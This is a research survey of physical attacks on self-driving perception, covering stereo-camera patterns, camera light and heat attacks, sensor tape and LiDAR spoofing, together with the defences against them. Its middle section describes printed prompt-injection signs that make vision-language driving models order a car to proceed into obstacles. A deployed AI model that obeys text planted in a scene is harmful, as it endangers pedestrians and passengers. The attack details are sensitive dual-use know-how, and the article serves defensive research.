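A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing images from two lenses mounted side by side. As Grunnet-Jepsen, Sweetser and colleagues (2019), in *Projectors for Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D4xx*, explain, the software first has to work out which point in the left image corresponds to which point in the right. The shift between the two is called the disparity, and nearby objects have a larger one than distant objects. For two parallel cameras, the distance *Z* is:

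*Z* = *fB*/*d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the lenses, and *d* is the disparity in pixels. With *f* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 0.12 metres, a disparity of 8 pixels means the object is 15 metres away.

To find the disparity, a typical program takes a small area of the left image and looks for the most similar area in the same row of the right image. A number plate or a scratch has only one good match, but evenly spaced stripes have many because the picture looks the same after a shift of one stripe interval. If the stripes in the example repeat every 4 pixels, the program may find a disparity of 12 or 4 instead of 8, which would put the object at 10 or 30 metres respectively. The same 4-pixel error therefore changes the distance more when it makes the object seem farther away.

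Engineers already knew that repeating patterns cause trouble for depth cameras, and Zhao, Nie and colleagues wrote a guide to the problem for one family of them, *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*. An attacker, however, needs a pattern that reliably produces a useful error. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier attacks for relying on unrealistic conditions, such as altering the left and right images separately, since a real object has to mislead both cameras with the same surface.

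To solve this, they searched among structured patterns instead of optimising each pixel, and tested the patterns on vehicles with industrial stereo cameras. In difficult conditions such as low light, the patterns scored above 0.4 on a measure of the share of pixels with the wrong disparity, while pixel-by-pixel attacks stayed near zero. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that simply repeating an optimised texture worked digitally but performed poorly once printed. Leaving regular gaps between the repetitions produced a striped patch that misled a commercial RealSense camera.

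Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues went further in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), showing that an attacker can control the false distance with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how manufacturers calibrate them. Sampling presumably matters because stripes rarely line up exactly with the pixels, so a wrong match between the two images can look slightly better than the correct one.

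On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The team also tested the attack on the RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. The learned models had a similar weakness, so replacing the matching algorithm with a neural network doesn't automatically solve the problem.

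The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack remained feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

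Needless braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind, but making an obstacle seem farther away than it is could be worse. At 40 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a system relying only on a distance estimate that is 20 metres too long could brake 1.8 seconds too late. How often this would cause a crash depends on whether radar, LiDAR or another camera supplies a better estimate.

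Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that stripes can also cause these errors without an attacker, for example when they occur in fences. Most optimised patches, by contrast, are unlikely to occur by chance. Makers of stereo systems therefore have a safety reason to fix the problem even without the threat of attack, and they can test for it with common objects.

### Printed words as instructions

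A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A driving system can show it the camera view, ask what the vehicle should do, and convert the answer into a command. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as:

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

The vision component *f*ᵥ processes the image *I*, the text component *f*ₜ processes the system's own prompt *p*, and the language model *f*ₗ combines their outputs to produce the answer *y*. If the image includes a sign with writing on it, the meaning of that writing can reach the language model with the rest of the scene. Nothing in this structure distinguishes the prompt, which the model should follow, from the sign's text, which it should treat as part of the scene. Planting instructions in material that a model is only supposed to analyse is called prompt injection.

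Burbano and colleagues looked for wording that would work from many viewpoints. A language model generated short phrases, the team tried them on the target model, and an optimiser then chose the best combination of words and colours. The attacker could query the target and knew its prompt but not its internal parameters.

The team tested the signs on DriveLM, a research driving system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about six camera images. On images that the optimiser had not used, adding a sign raised the rate at which GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer from 2.1% to 81.9%. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 33.1% to 51.3%. In one case, adding the sign changed GPT-4o's output from a correct instruction to stop for pedestrians on a crossing to an instruction to turn left.

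The team then printed signs for a small robot car. A second robot blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the command to proceed instead.

| Position of the printed sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the robot blocking the way | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Off to the side | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's explanations included the other robot and the risk of a collision, but the model still gave the order to proceed because the sign indicated that this was safe. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred better to new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, better reading could make this kind of attack easier, unless the model also gets better at identifying which text is trustworthy.

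These percentages describe the commands that the models gave for photographs from the robot's camera, so they are not collision rates. The comparison photographs contained no sign, so it is hard to tell how much an unoptimised sign would have achieved. A separate test on DriveLM gives some idea. Signs in plain colours made GPT-4o tell the car to proceed in 66% of cases, and optimising the colours raised this to 84%, so most of the effect came from the words. The signs also worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand them.

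Both models date from 2024, and the experiments don't show how current models or commercial driving systems would respond. *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026) notes that most studies of prompt injection in vision-language models still use digital images, which leaves much about physical attacks untested.

Patterns with no readable text can also mislead these models. *PhysPatch* (2025) gives an example in which a visually subtle optimised patch made GPT-4o report a stop sign that wasn't there, a perception error much like those in the traffic sign attacks. With a printed instruction, the model can describe the scene correctly and still choose a dangerous action, so a test that checks only object recognition would miss the problem.

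Making the model ignore all text would block the attack but would also stop it from obeying real signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses edited street scenes to show a model following text it should ignore and failing to obey a sign it should follow. The model turned right because of an advertisement. In another scene, it was told to drive forward and continued despite a "Road Closed" sign.

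Burbano and colleagues point out that accepting only authenticated instructions wouldn't work well on public roads either, because a car may need to follow a sign held up by a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the current situation. If pedestrians are on the crossing, a car should ignore a sign telling it to proceed, whoever placed the sign.

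## Light, heat, sound and radio signals aimed at cameras

An attacker can interfere with the camera itself, so that the picture is wrong before any model processes it, whereas printed patterns leave the camera working normally. A camera turns light into a picture in several steps, and different signals disturb different steps.

| Step | What the camera does | What can disturb it | Typical effect |
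|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Focuses light on the sensor | Bright light, or tape or a scratch on the glass | False shapes, streaks, shifted objects |
| Exposure | Collects light for a time that depends on the scene's brightness | Strong visible or infrared light | Glare, or a picture that is too dark |
| Readout | Records rows of pixels one after another | Flickering light | Stripes |
| Data link | Sends the readings to a processor | Electromagnetic interference | Coloured stripes, lost data |
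| Merging | Combines short and long exposures | Pulsed light | Darkening, glare, lost contrast |
| Stabilisation | Compensates for camera shake | Sound | Blur |

### Glare, infrared light and flicker

A strong light can saturate part of the sensor and hide whatever is behind the glare. Some of the light also reflects between the surfaces of the lens and forms a "ghost" away from the light source, while automatic exposure reacts to the brightness by darkening the whole scene. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how an attacker could use both effects to project patterns into a camera from a distance, creating a false object or changing how a real one looked.

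Aiming is a practical problem for such attacks. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note that earlier versions of laser attacks on vehicle cameras needed constant adjustment. They developed a real-time defence against these attacks.

Camera sensors also respond to invisible near-infrared light. Colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks most of it, but many surveillance cameras move the filter aside at night to film by infrared lamps. An attacker could then dazzle the camera without a guard noticing any light. According to *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), infrared attacks don't require access to the model, but the attacker first has to measure how the particular camera responds. The range of these attacks is less certain, since Khan and colleagues only assumed 10 to 100 metres for a simulation.

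Attackers can exploit a camera's row-by-row readout with a flickering light. Because the sensor records each row at a slightly different time, a light that switches on and off ten times during one readout leaves about ten bright and ten dark bands across the picture. If the flicker is fast enough, people see a steady light. The bands fade if each row's exposure lasts longer than a flicker cycle, because every row then collects a similar amount of light.

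Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, a 2024 attack that used flickering LEDs to create stripes in pictures of traffic signs. Its developers reported that the stripes were invisible to people but consistently misled sign recognition. Such attacks usually require the attacker to study the camera's timing beforehand. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not produce the stripes.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

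A sunlit road and a shaded pavement can differ too much in brightness for one exposure to capture both. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, which is called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout the sequence.

Domeke and colleagues developed an attack called FLASH that aims rapid pulses of light at the camera. In simplified form, the extra light *Q* that each exposure receives is:

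*Q* = *E* × *t*

*E* is the strength of the pulses at the camera, and *t* is the total time a pulse is on during that exposure. A long exposure may catch a pulse that a short one misses, so the two exposures no longer match and the software merges them badly.

The added light can make the picture darker. This may be because some cameras discard the long exposure when it is flooded with light and rely on the short one, which captures little light at night. Manufacturers keep secret how their cameras merge exposures, so the team could only observe the results. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but does not need access to the camera or exact synchronisation with it.

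The team tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, with the light source two metres away. They compared FLASH with two controls, a steady light of the same measured strength and a light that flashed at random frequencies. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under each control.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing | Main effect of FLASH |
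|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture repeatedly goes dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Picture sometimes goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Picture becomes brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than with steady light |
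| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |

On the Wyze camera, FLASH darkened an already dark picture only slightly, from a median brightness of 11.2 units with no added light to 9.0. Steady light raised the figure to 68.2 and random flashing to 81.5, so comparing FLASH with these lit scenes makes the darkening look larger than it was. The timing of the pulses clearly mattered, though, because FLASH made the camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, while neither control did so in any of its ten.

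The camera without HDR also darkened under FLASH. In 27.0% of its frames, the image was at least 50% darker than with steady light, and in 30.3% it was at least 50% darker than with random flashing. This suggests that merging is not the only cause and that pulsed light can disturb other parts of a camera too, although extreme darkening was most common on the iPhone and the Wyze camera.

Distance and ambient light limit the attack. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime scenes it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. On the real iPhone, moving the light from two metres to eight reduced the median change in brightness from 60.6 to 12.6 units. Ordinary indoor lighting reduced the change from about 60 units to 4.5.

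The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, mounted in a parked car with the pulsed light three metres in front of it. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was in the way, but under FLASH it displayed neither. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack. In the worst frame, the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign instead became brighter, with glare around them.

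Domeke and colleagues measured the recorded pictures and the display, not OpenPilot's internal detections, and they state that the test doesn't establish a failure of detection, planning or control. A missing path could mean that the software lost track of the road, or that it correctly stopped relying on a bad picture. The car never moved, so the test can't show what the driver would have had to do.

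The team's defence checks each exposure before merging and rejects any whose brightness differs too much from a clean or recent reference. In 756 simulated night scenes, it caught every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error in the finished picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

However, the simulation favoured the defence because it used three exposures and corrupted only the longest. If pulses reached several exposures, rejecting one might not be enough. A harmless change in lighting could also cause a false rejection, and a long attack might contaminate the recent reference. The unoptimised program added about 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera that records 30 pictures a second has only 33 milliseconds for each. Some newer sensors avoid this specific weakness by capturing bright and dark detail at the same time.

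### Heat sources and thermal cameras

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when visible-light cameras work poorly, such as at night or in fog. A false thermal image may therefore do the most harm when the visible image is least useful for correcting it.

In *The Heat is On* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues showed that an ordinary heat lamp can exploit three weaknesses in thermal cameras. They tested the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130 with three object detectors. Earlier researchers had mostly hidden people from detectors by changing what they wore, but a lamp beside the road can hide someone not involved in the attack.

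**Hiding a pedestrian.** A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, but the finished image usually has only 256 levels of brightness. The simplest way to convert one to the other is linear scaling:

*I*ₒᵤₜ = 255 × (*I* − *I*ₘᵢₙ)/(*I*ₘₐₓ − *I*ₘᵢₙ)

*I* is a pixel's raw reading, and *I*ₘᵢₙ and *I*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest readings in the image. Suppose the readings range from 6,500 to 7,500, with a pedestrian at 7,200 in front of a wall at 6,700. The pedestrian is then about 128 levels brighter than the wall. If a lamp raises the highest reading to 14,000, the difference shrinks to 17 levels, and the pedestrian almost blends into the wall despite being as warm as before.

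Automotive thermal cameras often use plateau equalisation, which normally preserves contrast better than linear scaling. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, it behaves like linear scaling when no heat level occurs often enough in the image to reach a preset limit. With a typical limit of 2,500, this happened in 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public collections. An attacker can therefore often wait for a suitable scene instead of creating one.

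With the lamp two metres from the T2S, the pedestrian's brightness in the image fell by 91%, and with the lamp 20 metres away it fell by 50%. The pedestrian's position made no difference. In an outdoor test at night, a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres in front of the cameras. The detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp, but never in the Boson and T2S images with the lamp on. In images from the XK-C130, which uses its own undisclosed method, they found the pedestrian at most 46% of the time with the lamp on.

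The team then drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. The detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of the Boson and T2S images and 43% to 78% of the XK-C130 images. For the night-time crossing, the team set the Boson's plateau limit high enough to trigger the weakness, so that test shows what happens in a vulnerable scene but not how often a Boson camera would encounter one.

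**Leaving a false pedestrian behind.** The pixels of a thermal sensor drift as temperatures change, so the camera recalibrates itself every few minutes. It keeps a running average of the readings at each pixel and uses it to estimate how much to correct that pixel:

*A*ₜ = *ωI*ₜ + (1 − *ω*)*A*ₜ₋₁

*A*ₜ is the new average, *A*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one, *I*ₜ is the latest reading, and *ω* is the weight the latest reading receives, about 0.2 for the T2S. After a lamp has been in view for ten updates, its heat accounts for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the average. If the lamp then disappears, the camera keeps subtracting its heat, which leaves a dark mark in the shape of the lamp until the next calibration. If the lamp is shaped like a person, detectors classify the mark as a pedestrian.

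On a 500-metre drive at 40 km/h, the detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from the T2S, 83.6% from the XK-C130 and 55.1% from the Boson. The mark strengthens gradually after the calibration. It took about 31 seconds to reach full strength on the T2S, 41 seconds on the XK-C130 and 2 minutes 48 seconds on the Boson, so the attacker may be gone before it has any effect.

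Getting the mark into the camera is harder. In the outdoor tests, the lamp was half a metre from the T2S and XK-C130 and three metres from the Boson. It had to stay there for between 5 seconds and a minute at night, and longer during the day. Keeping a lamp that close for that long is more plausible at a red light than in moving traffic. The mark also stays the same size as the car drives on, whereas a real pedestrian gets larger as the car approaches. A good tracker might therefore reject it, but the published success rates are for detectors alone.

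**Reflecting a shape inside the lens.** Heat can also reflect between lens surfaces and form a ghost on the opposite side of the image centre. If the lamp appears at (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) and the centre is at (*x*ₒ, *y*ₒ), the ghost appears at:

(2*x*ₒ − *x*ₛ, 2*y*ₒ − *y*ₛ)

Such a ghost usually takes the shape of the lens opening in a visible-light camera. But thermal cameras' lenses and round openings preserve the shape of the heat source, so the ghost can look like a person.

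With a stationary Boson camera two metres from the lamp, all three detectors reported a pedestrian in every image. When the camera moved at only 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. The attack worked at one to two metres, and the team estimates a larger heat source could extend the range to 4.5 metres. This attack is probably the least practical of the three on the road, because the heat source has to move with the camera.

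The team designed a defence for each weakness:

| Weakness | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image scaling | Ignore sudden spikes of very hot pixels when setting the contrast | Faster R-CNN found a pedestrian beside the lamp in 96.3% to 100% of images at 5 to 20 metres |
| Calibration | Stop correcting a pixel if its average keeps rising for too long | The false pedestrian disappeared from the recorded test, and a real one remained detectable |
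| Lens reflection | Darken the area opposite any very hot region | The defence suppressed every ghost in the test |

These results are encouraging, but an attacker who knows the defences might get around them. The calibration defence restarts its count whenever a pixel's average falls, so a heat source of varying strength might avoid triggering it. The reflection defence darkens the area where the software expects a ghost, which might hide a real pedestrian standing there. The detectors predate 2025, so the exact error rates may not apply to current models. But the contrast loss and false shapes arise inside the camera, so a newer detector would receive the same flawed image.

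*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* compares these attacks with hot and cold patches placed in the scene. The patches require less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene. They also need a different defense, because the heat pattern is real and would still reach the detector even with better image processing.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Some cameras use a gyroscope to detect shaking and shift the lens or the picture to compensate. If sound makes the gyroscope register a false movement, the camera compensates for it and blurs an otherwise sharp picture. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this effect, according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues.

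For a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels, a false rotation of *θ* shifts the picture by about:

*f* × tan *θ*

With *f* = 1,000 pixels and a false rotation of half a degree, the shift is about 9 pixels. A person half a metre wide and 50 metres away is 10 pixels wide in the image, so blur of this size could make them hard to detect. At 10 metres the same person is 50 pixels wide, and the blur matters much less.

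The attack affects only cameras whose stabiliser relies on motion sensors, and none of the sound attacks on such sensors that Xiao and colleagues reviewed reached beyond 7.7 metres. A camera could compare the gyroscope's readings with the movement between successive pictures and turn the stabiliser off if they don't match. Darkness or heavy blur could make this check unreliable by hiding the movement.

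Electromagnetic interference can disrupt the link between a camera's sensor and its processor. Most colour sensors record red, green and blue at different pixels in a fixed pattern. If the processor loses a row of data, it can assign the wrong colours to the rows that follow, which produces coloured stripes. Thermal cameras have no colour pattern, but they also depend on this link. Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite an attack that interrupted the data from a thermal sensor and introduced numerical errors.

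Many radio-wave attacks work only within 10 centimetres, so they are difficult to carry out from the roadside, but someone might hide a small transmitter near a camera. Shielding reduces the interference. A checksum, a short code calculated from the data, lets the processor detect that a row of the image has changed in transit, but it can't restore the missing part.

### Tape and scratches on the sensor window

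Instead of aiming a signal at a camera or LiDAR sensor, an attacker who can touch it can stick a specific kind of tape over it, which changes where objects appear to be. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this "perspective-shift attack", which researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026.

A simple calculation shows why a small shift matters. If a film bends all incoming light by an angle *δ*, an object at distance *Z* appears to move sideways by:

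*Z* × tan *δ*

A bend of one degree shifts an object's apparent position sideways by about 17 centimetres at 10 metres and 52 centimetres at 30 metres. The error at 30 metres could be enough to place a pedestrian on the kerb when they are in the road. A LiDAR sensor could make a similar mistake even if it measured the distance correctly, because it would assign the reflection to the wrong direction.

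The attacker must touch the sensor but does not need to get inside the car. Laskov points out that both types of sensor can be reached from outside and that owners may rarely check them for tape. A parked car is therefore an easier target than a moving one, and the tape keeps working after the attacker leaves.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a related attack, called SLASH, in which a scratch on the lens turns small bright lights into streaks. The streaks bias the distances that a model estimates from a single camera, and they also affect 3D object detection. In physical experiments, the errors were well above the normal variation in the estimates. Unlike the tape, the scratch has no effect until a suitable light is in view, so a check in daylight might miss it.

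Inspecting and cleaning the sensors would remove tape, but a scratched window needs replacing. A car could also check for a constant offset between its camera and LiDAR while driving. That should reveal tape on one of them, unless the system treats the offset as ordinary misalignment and recalibrates. Tape that shifted both sensors' readings in the same direction would be harder to detect this way, because the readings would still agree.

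## LiDAR: false, missing and redirected laser returns

If a LiDAR pulse returns after a time *t*, the distance *d* to the object that reflected it is:

*d* = *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, and dividing by 2 accounts for the trip out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a return that arrives 66.7 nanoseconds late makes an object appear 10 metres too far away. The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions for each scan.

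A basic sensor treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo, wherever it came from. An attacker can exploit this with a laser or a mirror, or disturb the electronics instead.

| Method | How it works | Effect on the point cloud | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected returns | A laser sends pulses timed to look like echoes | False objects | Where the sensor is pointing at each instant |
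| High-rate pulses | A laser floods the receiver | Real objects vanish among random points | Where the sensor is |
| Mirrors | A mirror redirects the sensor's own light | False objects, or missing real ones | Where the vehicle will drive |
| Electromagnetic interference | Radio waves disturb the electronics | Wrong distances, missing or false points, or a shutdown | The model of the sensor |

Lasers and mirrors provide in-band inputs, while electromagnetic interference is an out-of-band input.

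### Adding and erasing points with a laser

In the simplest injection attack, the attacker records one of the sensor's pulses and sends it back a moment later. A false point made this way can't appear closer to the sensor than the attacker is, because the pulse has to reach the attacker first. Suppose an attacker 50 metres away wants to put a false obstacle 10 metres in front of the sensor. The return has to arrive 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, but light takes 167 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres. The attacker therefore has to send the pulse 100 nanoseconds before the sensor fires, which works only if the sensor's timing is predictable.

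Older sensors repeat a fixed scan pattern that an attacker can predict. Many newer ones vary the timing of their pulses at random. Manufacturers introduced this to stop LiDAR sensors from interfering with each other, but it also breaks up false objects. If the timing varies by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it, and a false wall becomes a scattered cloud of points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues conclude in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025) that random timing makes synchronised injection practically impossible.

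Erasing real objects doesn't require such precise timing. In a high-rate removal attack, the attacker fires pulses so quickly that some arrive during every measurement. The sensor usually keeps only the strongest peak, so a stronger attack pulse replaces the real echo and the point ends up at a random distance. A pedestrian's points scatter, and the detector no longer finds the pedestrian. Randomizing the sensor's timing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't trying to match it.

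This attack is a form of jamming. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes jamming as simple to carry out but usually easy to detect, because it abruptly changes the density of points. Injection is less noticeable but harder to sustain against a moving vehicle.

Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting. The sensor sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them at random, and accepts only pairs of echoes with the same interval. A flood of pulses can still match by chance. The probability is roughly:

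*P* = min(1, *τ*/*g*)

*τ* is the mismatch that the sensor tolerates, and *g* is the gap between attack pulses. The sensor accepts a false pair in about 5% of measurements if the gap is 20 times the tolerance, and in all of them once the gap is as short as the tolerance.

Firing faster, though, overheats the attacker's laser and leaves it too weak to outshine the real echo. Sato and colleagues' adaptive attack avoids this by firing rapid bursts only while the sensor is scanning the target, which gives the laser time to cool. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the sensor's timing.

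In indoor tests on two sensors with fingerprinting, the adaptive attack removed 100% of the points from the Hesai AT128 and 96% from the Hesai XT32 across a 20-degree area, large enough to contain most nearby road users. The ordinary high-rate attack removed about 20% at most. Widening the area to 60 degrees reduced the adaptive attack's removal rate to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32, because the laser had less time to cool. A third sensor, the Livox Mid-360, had such a loose fingerprint check that even the ordinary attack worked.

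### From 5 km/h to 60 km/h

Most earlier experiments used a stationary sensor. In the eight previous studies that Sato and colleagues list, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h, and no attack worked from more than 15 metres away. One reason was the difficulty of aiming, since a one-degree error misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. The team's software, using an ordinary camera, could find a LiDAR sensor at 5 metres but not at 10 metres.

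The team therefore used an infrared camera to pick up the light that the LiDAR emits. The camera detected three different sensors in 90% to 100% of attempts at up to 20 metres. The tracking software compared successive frames and predicted the sensor's position when a frame showed no light. A motor turned the attack laser to follow the car, and a wide beam compensated for small aiming errors.

For the main test, the team placed the laser beside a private road, with a pedestrian 10 metres from the laser and 2 metres from the lane. A human driver approached at 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed, and the attack started when the car was about 110 metres from the laser. The team used the ordinary high-rate attack on the Livox Horizon, which has a randomised scan pattern but no fingerprinting, and the adaptive attack on the AT128. The table shows the success rates at 60 km/h and how often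 each detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detection without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
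| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

Higher speeds didn't make the attacks noticeably less effective. The Horizon result is more worrying because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. A car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would probably stop too late.

Against the AT128, the adaptive attack became less reliable within 40 metres, mainly because the team's equipment sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's light and so didn't fire. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the frames at 10 to 40 metres, so the success rates there don't show how much the attack contributed. If the car detected the pedestrian again at 35 metres, it might still be able to stop.

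Sato and colleagues also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h during the high-rate attack. In a separate injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when it stopped for a false wall, and it stayed there until the attack ended.

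These tests show that erased points can lead to a collision. However, the vehicle had an older LiDAR sensor without random timing or fingerprinting, and the software is now out of date. A human drove in the fast tests and the self-driving tests were slow, so no experiment showed a self-driving car hitting something at 60 km/h. The team still considered the risk serious enough to notify five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies before publication.

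The injection results also show that a dense false object is hard to create close to the car. A real car 2 metres wide fills about 6 degrees of the sensor's view at 20 metres and 23 degrees at 5 metres, and the number of points on it grows roughly 16-fold. The false wall instead lost points as the car approached. At 60 km/h, it averaged 1,016 points at 20 to 30 metres from the car but only 410 at less than 10 metres, where it spanned less than 5 degrees. One likely reason is that the direction from the laser to the car changes faster as the car gets closer.

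Simulations can miss this problem. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates roadside injection and removal, cites earlier work in which attackers injected thousands of points per scan. But *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports an outdoor test on a moving vehicle in which the attack injected points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers. A sparse false object can still cause a dangerous stop, but a check that compares an object's distance with its number of points might reject it.

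### Stronger fingerprints and recovered scans

Adding pulses makes the fingerprint more complex, but Sato and colleagues point out that twice as many pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, while splitting the same power among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, kept two pulses but also varied their relative strength. If the pulses leave the sensor with strengths in the ratio 5:3 and only 1% of the light returns, the echoes still have a ratio of 5:3. The sensor accepts a pair only if both conditions hold:

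|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ *τ* and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ *ε*

*τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. Attack pulses of equal strength fail the second condition even if they match the interval. Under a high-rate attack, the method preserved 73% of the measurements of a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away, whereas no measurements survived without it.

That result comes from an indoor proof of concept. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the prototype chip has not yet run the check in real time. They tested only the ordinary high-rate attack, not the adaptive one. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses might preserve both the interval and the ratio, so stopping relay attacks would require another defence.

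Another approach is to accept the attack pulses and remove them afterwards. This can be done with the full waveform, a record of all the light that arrived during each measurement, which still contains the real echo even if the attack pulses are stronger. Ordinary noise filters can't do this with a jammed point cloud, because the sensor has already discarded the real echoes and kept random points.

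*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove attack pulses that relies on modern sensors measuring several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same attack pulses appear in all the waveforms recorded at that moment. Real echoes differ because each of the sensor's beams hits something different. The team trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software then deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining peak.

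In simulated attacks on a driving dataset, subtracting the average waveform recovered 38% of the points, while PULSAR-Net recovered 86%. In a real high-rate attack on a production-ready sensor, PULSAR-Net restored 92% of the erased vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h, even though it was trained entirely on synthetic data. It processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

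This is the most promising defence against jamming so far, but it needs waveforms that most commercial sensors discard. The real-world results cover only vehicles, and pedestrians reflect fewer pulses. An attacker who knew about the network could try to make attack pulses look more like echoes, though producing different patterns in neighbouring receivers would be difficult from a distance.

### Mirrors

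A mirror attack uses the sensor's own pulses, so they have the correct timing and fingerprint. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and returns the same way, the sensor calculates the distance as:

*d* = (distance to the mirror) + (distance from the mirror to the wall)

The sensor cannot detect the bounce, so it places the point along the direction in which the pulse left. If a mirror is 5 metres away and a wall is 7 metres from the mirror, a false piece of wall appears 12 metres away, behind the mirror.

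Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this on a car running Autoware. As they increased the mirror area, the detector first reported an unknown object, then a car with 65% confidence, and finally a car with 74%. Driving itself at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the false object. The mirror's angle determined how early the object appeared, and therefore how abruptly the car braked. In a CARLA simulation, the car braked from about 25 km/h and a following vehicle ran into it, although this result depends partly on the simple rules that controlled the following vehicle.

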